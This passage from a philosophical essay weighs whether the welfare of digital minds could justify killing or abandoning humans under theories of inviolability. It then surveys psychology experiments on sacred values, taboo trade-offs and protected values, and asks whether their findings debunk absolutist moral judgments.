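McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about improvements to existing capacities, but he thinks enhancement might also produce new ones, just as self-consciousness emerged from simpler capacities in animals. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that humans only believe they have, or might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He finds it "too congenial to be true" that the highest threshold happens to lie just below us. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further,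 arguing that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons is committed to giving radically enhanced persons a higher status.

McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing. Even if he is right, a digital mind would not become more inviolable merely by running faster or feeling more pleasure, since neither requires a new capacity of the kind he describes. A super-beneficiary therefore need not be a super-patient, and defenders of dignity can accept that some possible beings have a higher status than humans while denying that an enormous capacity for happiness is enough to confer it.

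### What inviolability protects

Killing the thousand people violates their status even though the official has no use for their bodies, because inviolability protects people from harm as well as from being used. If gains in happiness don't count towards the threshold, the killing is forbidden at every value of *w*.

Whether the official may cut off the energy that the thousand people need again depends on who owns it. If they own it, cutting it off is as wrong as killing them. But inviolability gives people no general right to be helped. If the state has been supplying the energy, the official could give it instead to digital minds with a stronger claim, and the thousand people could die without anyone treating them in a way their status forbids.

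Woollard's rule would protect them better. If the official leaves the energy on, no digital mind dies and the official makes no great sacrifice, so Save forbids letting the thousand die, however high *w* is. But if 120,000 digital persons of equal status needed the energy to survive, Save would require the official to let the thousand die, or even to kill them if that were the only way to obtain the energy.

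A defender could combine inviolability with a duty not to let people die merely to make others happier. This would protect the thousand in both cases without allowing the official to kill them to save a larger group. It would also bring back a problem with lexical priority, since a government might have to keep spending on one more patient until nobody had any comforts left. The exception for excessive burdens could prevent this, but only if it also covered burdens on people other than the agent. Digital minds could then argue that losing 120,000 × *w* in happiness is an excessive burden.

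Burri's account gives people authority over their bodies and minds, so taking only their surplus does not violate their inviolability. A defender who thinks people have equally strong rights over their property would also forbid taking the surplus, but would then protect holidays as strongly as lives. The table does not account for such property rights.

| What the official does | Inviolability, if happiness never counts towards the threshold | Inviolability, if a gain of 1,000 times the loss is enough | Woollard's Save |
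|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the thousand | Forbidden at every *w* | Forbidden until *w* reaches about 333 | Forbidden at every *w* |
| Cuts off energy they own and need | Forbidden at every *w* | Forbidden until *w* reaches about 333 | Forbidden at every *w* |
| Stops supplying energy they need | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden at every *w* |
| Takes only their surplus | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

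In cases marked "not forbidden" in the table, an official who otherwise ought to produce the most welfare must make the transfer once *w* is high enough.

If people have the status of inviolability because they can set their own goals and act on them, a digital mind that can do the same has it too. The official would then be wrong to delete one such mind to free energy that would save five humans, even if the mind is no happier than they are.

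## Sacred values and taboo trade-offs: what experiments show

Several arguments for protecting dignity depend on the judgment that nobody may kill people to make others happier, no matter how much happier. Psychologists have studied judgments like this by asking people to trade lives, forests or holy land for money and other benefits. Their experiments show when people refuse such trades and what changes their minds, which affects how much we should trust the judgment.

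### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary values or trade it for them. Sacred values need not be religious. Racial equality can be sacred to liberals, for example, and personal autonomy to libertarians. The definition concerns what people declare, and they may choose quite differently in practice.

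In a routine trade-off, someone exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house. In a taboo trade-off, they exchange a sacred value for an ordinary good, for example by selling their vote. In a tragic trade-off, they must choose between two sacred values, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them to judge five routine transactions, such as paying a cleaner, and nine that most Americans would probably find taboo, including the sale of votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. They measured "moral outrage", which combines anger, harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the transaction, and a wish to shun or punish that person. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians, of whom there were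 only 12, hardly minded the taboo transactions, while the socialists disliked even some of the routine ones.

The experiment also tested for "moral cleansing", in which people who merely think about a taboo trade-off feel tainted and try to reaffirm the value it threatens. Students said how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives averaged about 5.6 out of 7 if they had just read the taboo transactions, but 4.4 if they answered before reading them. Tetlock and colleagues admit that reading the list may instead have made such markets seem a more serious threat.

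### The administrator who hesitates

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for equipment and for salaries that would attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, he has one liver for two equally sick boys. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. The table gives their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

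| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought worse of Robert for hesitating when the alternative was money, even if he went on to save Johnny, but they thought better of him for hesitating when the alternative was another child. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with Raz's idea that some commitments require people not to compare certain things. In their words, "to compare is to destroy": a person who seriously asks whether a child is worth $1 million has already betrayed the child.

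A simpler explanation is that hesitation reveals character. If Robert finds the choice difficult, he was presumably close to keeping the money and might keep it next time. Even someone who compares lives with money, but ranks lives far higher, would hold that against him. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because whenever Robert was slow, he also found the decision difficult. In the taboo version, hesitating also raised average outrage less than keeping the money did, by about one and a quarter points compared with about three.

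### Unpleasant but easy

People who face these choices themselves react similarly. In Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (2008), students in Zurich imagined, for example, that they led a village council and had to choose between flood protection and improving the look of the village square. A tragic scenario involved a choice between workplace safety and environmental protection, and a routine one a choice between jobs. The table shows the average ratings from the first experiment, on seven-point scales.

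| Type of trade-off | Difficulty | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.28 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.75 |

The taboo choices were slightly more unpleasant than the routine ones, but easier. In a second experiment with 130 students, taboo choices were again the easiest and tragic ones the hardest, though the emotional difference between taboo and routine choices was not statistically significant. In *What's bad is easy* (2007), Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin also found that people dislike decisions about taboo values but find them easy.

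Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a heuristic, a shortcut that lets a single reason settle the choice. Similarly, the psychologist Steven Sloman argues in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* that such values are powerful because they spare people the hardest part of a decision, which is working out how much each consideration matters. For example, people who never drink don't have to decide whether they have had enough.

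But a choice can also be easy because one option is worth much more. Most people would protect a village from floods before improving its square, whether or not they thought anything sacred was at stake. On average, the students rated flood protection as a sacred value at 4.77 out of 7 in the first experiment and 4.07 in the second, so many of them may have thought it much more important without considering it sacred.

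### Does the amount of harm matter?

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for any benefit. They propose that these values express rules about actions rather than concern for consequences. If so, people who hold them should be insensitive to quantity. Someone with a protected value against abortion might say that one abortion is as bad as a hundred, and people with a protected value for forests do tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one.

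That does not fit the version of lexical priority that counts losses of dignity. It is closer to what Kerstein calls the orthodox Kantian view, on which the worth of persons cannot be added together.

The insensitivity may depend on how researchers ask the question. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, told 74 undergraduates about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some other species downstream. Half the students named the largest number of downstream species they would sacrifice. Those with a protected value for fish species gave smaller numbers than the others, as earlier studies had found. The other half answered yes or no to sacrificing 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. In this format, students with the protected value were willing to sacrifice more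 species than the others were.

The same reversal appeared when participants chose between two areas of forest. It was not statistically reliable when they chose between two refugee camps, a case in which nearly all of them had a protected value. Bartels and Medin think that asking for a maximum draws attention to whether one should do any harm at all, while a list of numbers draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to selling an heirloom. Someone who respects the heirloom may be reluctant to sell it at any price but, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price for the same reason.

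Studies also conflict on whether people with protected values are less willing to act. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, linked protected values to a reluctance to cause harm by acting, even to prevent greater harm. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with such values were more inclined to act, and that describing the outcomes as gains or losses did not affect their choices.

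Anyone who sacrifices two species to save twenty is still putting species first, so these results don't show that people would trade what they protect for a different kind of good. To find out whether they would, researchers have to offer them that trade.

### Offers that make people angrier

Most early studies asked American students about hypothetical choices in which they had nothing at stake. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast these studies with surveys of random samples of people involved in a real conflict. One such survey, *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* by Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), covered 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza.

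The researchers classed people as absolutists if they rejected any compromise on an issue, no matter how great the benefit to their people. By this measure, 46% of the settlers were absolutists on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees on the right of return. Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One set of versions for the settlers went roughly as follows:

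- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and there are two states.
- The deal is the same, but the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The deal is the same as the first, but the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The money made non-absolutist settlers and students less hostile to the deals, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. A sacrifice by the other side did soften the absolutists. Among absolutist settlers, the Palestinians' symbolic concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three-quarters. The concessions were designed to add no material benefit, and they did not seem to make people more confident that a deal would succeed.

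The insult people may feel at any offer of money from an enemy or a foreign power cannot fully explain the absolutists' reaction, because non-absolutists received the same offers and became less hostile. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) repeats the warning that trying to buy off devoted adversaries may backfire, but acknowledges that people in such conflicts also do a good deal of ordinary calculation.

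### How firm are the refusals?

People often admit exceptions to values they call absolute when someone questions them. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) gave 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest. The students said in 57% of their answers that the action was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When an interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would justify the action, they could do so about half the time, but they changed only about 10% of their absolute answers.

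In a later experiment, people wrote down benefits that might justify certain actions. The share of absolute answers about those actions fell from 48% to 34%, while answers about other actions stayed the same. However, people with protected values mostly thought of benefits to the same thing they wanted to protect. They would give up lives to save more lives, or species to save more species. They named a different kind of benefit in only nine cases. Their answers count against an absolute ban on sacrificing some people to save others, but mostly leave open whether any amount of happiness could justify such a sacrifice.

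The evidence about risk is more damaging. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, for example by causing a fatal allergy or the extinction of a wild plant. They counted people as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved it anyway when the benefit was certain.

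| Chance of harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Baron and Leshner point out that a policy applied often enough turns a small risk into a near certainty, so people who will accept no harm should refuse small risks too. They concede that people may treat very small chances as zero, which some versions of lexical priority allow. But some people with protected values accepted a one-in-ten chance of harm, which is far too large to treat as zero. In another experiment, such people were more willing to accept harm when there was less of it, despite the claim that quantity does not matter to them.

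Conflicts between two protected values also caused little trouble. Participants imagined being the US president and had to choose which of two government programmes to cut, such as famine relief or protection for endangered species. When they had declared both programmes protected, they said about two-thirds of the time that it would not be immoral to cut either one to spare the other. In 23% of cases, they said that such choices can always be avoided. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

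Describing a trade-off differently can have a similar effect. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

A sacred value may also weaken without anyone proposing to trade it. In *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values*, Ruttan and Nordgren (2021) studied people who saw others use such a value for their own purposes, as a company might use patriotism to sell cars. These people then regarded the value as less sacred, gave less to related causes and resisted trade-offs less. Ruttan and Nordgren think this happens partly because such uses provoke less outrage than a taboo trade-off, so people are slower to defend the value. By the same logic, businesses or politicians who invoked human dignity only when it suited them might weaken that value more than someone who openly proposed to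 trade it away.

### Which structure fits the behaviour?

People say that no benefit is large enough to justify giving up a sacred value, which fits lexical priority, but their anger fits it less well. If sacred land has lexical priority over money, giving it up for $100 billion is worse than keeping it but better than giving it up for nothing, so the money should not make people angrier. The absolutists who heard about the money were angrier than those who did not.

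If people refuse to weigh the land against money, their anger is easier to understand, because a larger payment makes it more obvious that someone is treating the land as merchandise. But a refusal to rank the options can't alone explain why people condemned Robert for keeping the money but not for promptly saving Johnny. Raz's exclusionary reasons explain both reactions. If money is not allowed to count as a reason for letting a child die, Robert does wrong by acting on it, and a larger sum gives him no better excuse.

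The best explanation of why people accept small risks and think of exceptions is that they put a high but finite price on what they hold sacred. This can also explain the settlers' anger if accepting payment would mark them as people whose loyalties are for sale, and a larger payment would be more humiliating. Their price for the land would then include compensation for this humiliation, so a higher offer could also raise their price.

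People might also think that exceptions exist but that nobody can recognize them reliably, so the sensible precaution is never to make one. Baron and Leshner offered this answer to 50 participants, who chose it only 9% of the time and said 38% of the time that they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. Few participants therefore seem to have held their values as rules of thumb for producing the best results.

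No single structure fits all the results. People may come closest to following a rule against exchanging sacred things for ordinary ones, which they apply strictly when the exchange is obvious but much less strictly when the harm is improbable or the exchange is described differently. If so, the official would meet fierce resistance to killing a thousand people for their energy, but perhaps very little to an electricity upgrade that was almost certain to kill someone eventually.

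### When the gain is also sacred

Most of these studies set a sacred value against money, but in the official's case the gain is the welfare of digital minds. If people came to regard that welfare as sacred too, the trade would be tragic rather than taboo. Judging by the reactions to Robert, they would then respect an official who agonized over the decision, and might not be outraged by either choice.

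The line between taboo and tragic trade-offs is unclear because it can depend on how a choice is described. Johnny's $1 million would have bought equipment and attracted good doctors, which would presumably have saved other patients. If the participants had read about those patients by name, the same choice might have seemed tragic. Similarly, an advocate for digital minds could describe a trade-off in terms of 120,000 happy years, while an opponent could describe it in terms of electricity for computers.

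Still, offering welfare instead of money does not automatically make a trade acceptable. Some versions of the peace deals added the promise of a life of peace and prosperity, and this made absolutists more hostile, just as adding money did. Those benefits were for their own people, so they might be even less willing to give up something sacred to benefit strangers.

It may also matter that the trade would give the digital minds a benefit rather than spare them a loss. Ritov and Baron found that some people will sacrifice a protected value to prevent losses but not to obtain gains, so resistance to this trade should be stronger. But what counts as a loss depends on the starting point, and someone could describe refusing the trade as depriving the minds of years they were about to enjoy.

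None of these experiments set human lives against the happiness of digital minds. A good test of how people see that choice would be to ask what they think of an official who takes a long time to decide in favour of the humans. If they thought worse of the official for hesitating, they would be treating the minds' happiness like money, and if they thought better of the official, they would be treating it more like the life of a second child.

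### A bias or a reason?

Some people think findings like these debunk the judgment that no amount of happiness could justify killing. To debunk a belief in this sense is to show that it comes from a process that would produce it whether or not it was true. Here the process would be a habit of declaring, without thinking hard about what might be gained, that some things must never be traded away.

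In Baron and Leshner's first experiment, 90% of students said that no benefit could justify a company dumping its trash in a local river, but only 64% said the same about doctors taking dying patients' organs without consent. The order stayed the same after further thought, as students found exceptions more often for the organs than for the trash. If people call a ban on dumping trash absolute more readily than a ban on taking organs, their calling something absolute is weak evidence that it is.

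Sloman adds that sacred values can serve a group's purposes. He reports that Iran's leaders campaigned to persuade their people that having nuclear weapons should be a sacred value. He also describes a study by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, who had students read absolutist arguments about issues such as gun ownership. The students became more likely to say an issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics, but their opinions on it did not change. In *The Cost of Conviction*, a 2026 abstract, Sloman reports that thinking about an issue in terms of sacred values rather than consequences makes people less willing to compromise and more easily outraged.

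However, Sloman says that morality requires us to hold some values sacred, including not harming others. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly thinks, in *Tetlock and Taboo*, that the taboo against markets in organs is silly, but that it is wrong to murder innocent people for their organs even if this would save many lives. Some things may deserve to be held sacred even though people apply the idea too widely, but anyone who keeps some taboos and drops others needs a reason for where they draw the line.

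The debunking argument also applies to judgments that favour the trade. Bartels and Medin suggest that a list of increasing numbers may imply to participants that some trade is appropriate, so answers in that format are no more neutral than the others. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected their approval of a harmful decision when they evaluated it alone. When they evaluated both options side by side, total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. A utilitarian may say that seeing both options corrects a mistake. A defender of dignity may reply that it invites people to compare totals, which is what is in dispute. The experiment shows that presentation affects people's judgments, but it cannot show which presentation produces correct ones.

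Insensitivity to the size of the gain is similarly hard to interpret. Someone who refuses to kill the thousand people at every value of *w* may be unable to imagine how much happiness a very high *w* represents, or may understand it and think the amount is irrelevant. Both would give the same answer to a survey, so the answer alone supports neither the debunker nor the defender of dignity. Their reasons would be better evidence, because a rise in *w* gives people reason to reconsider if they have failed to picture the gain, but not if they object that the thousand are not replaceable.
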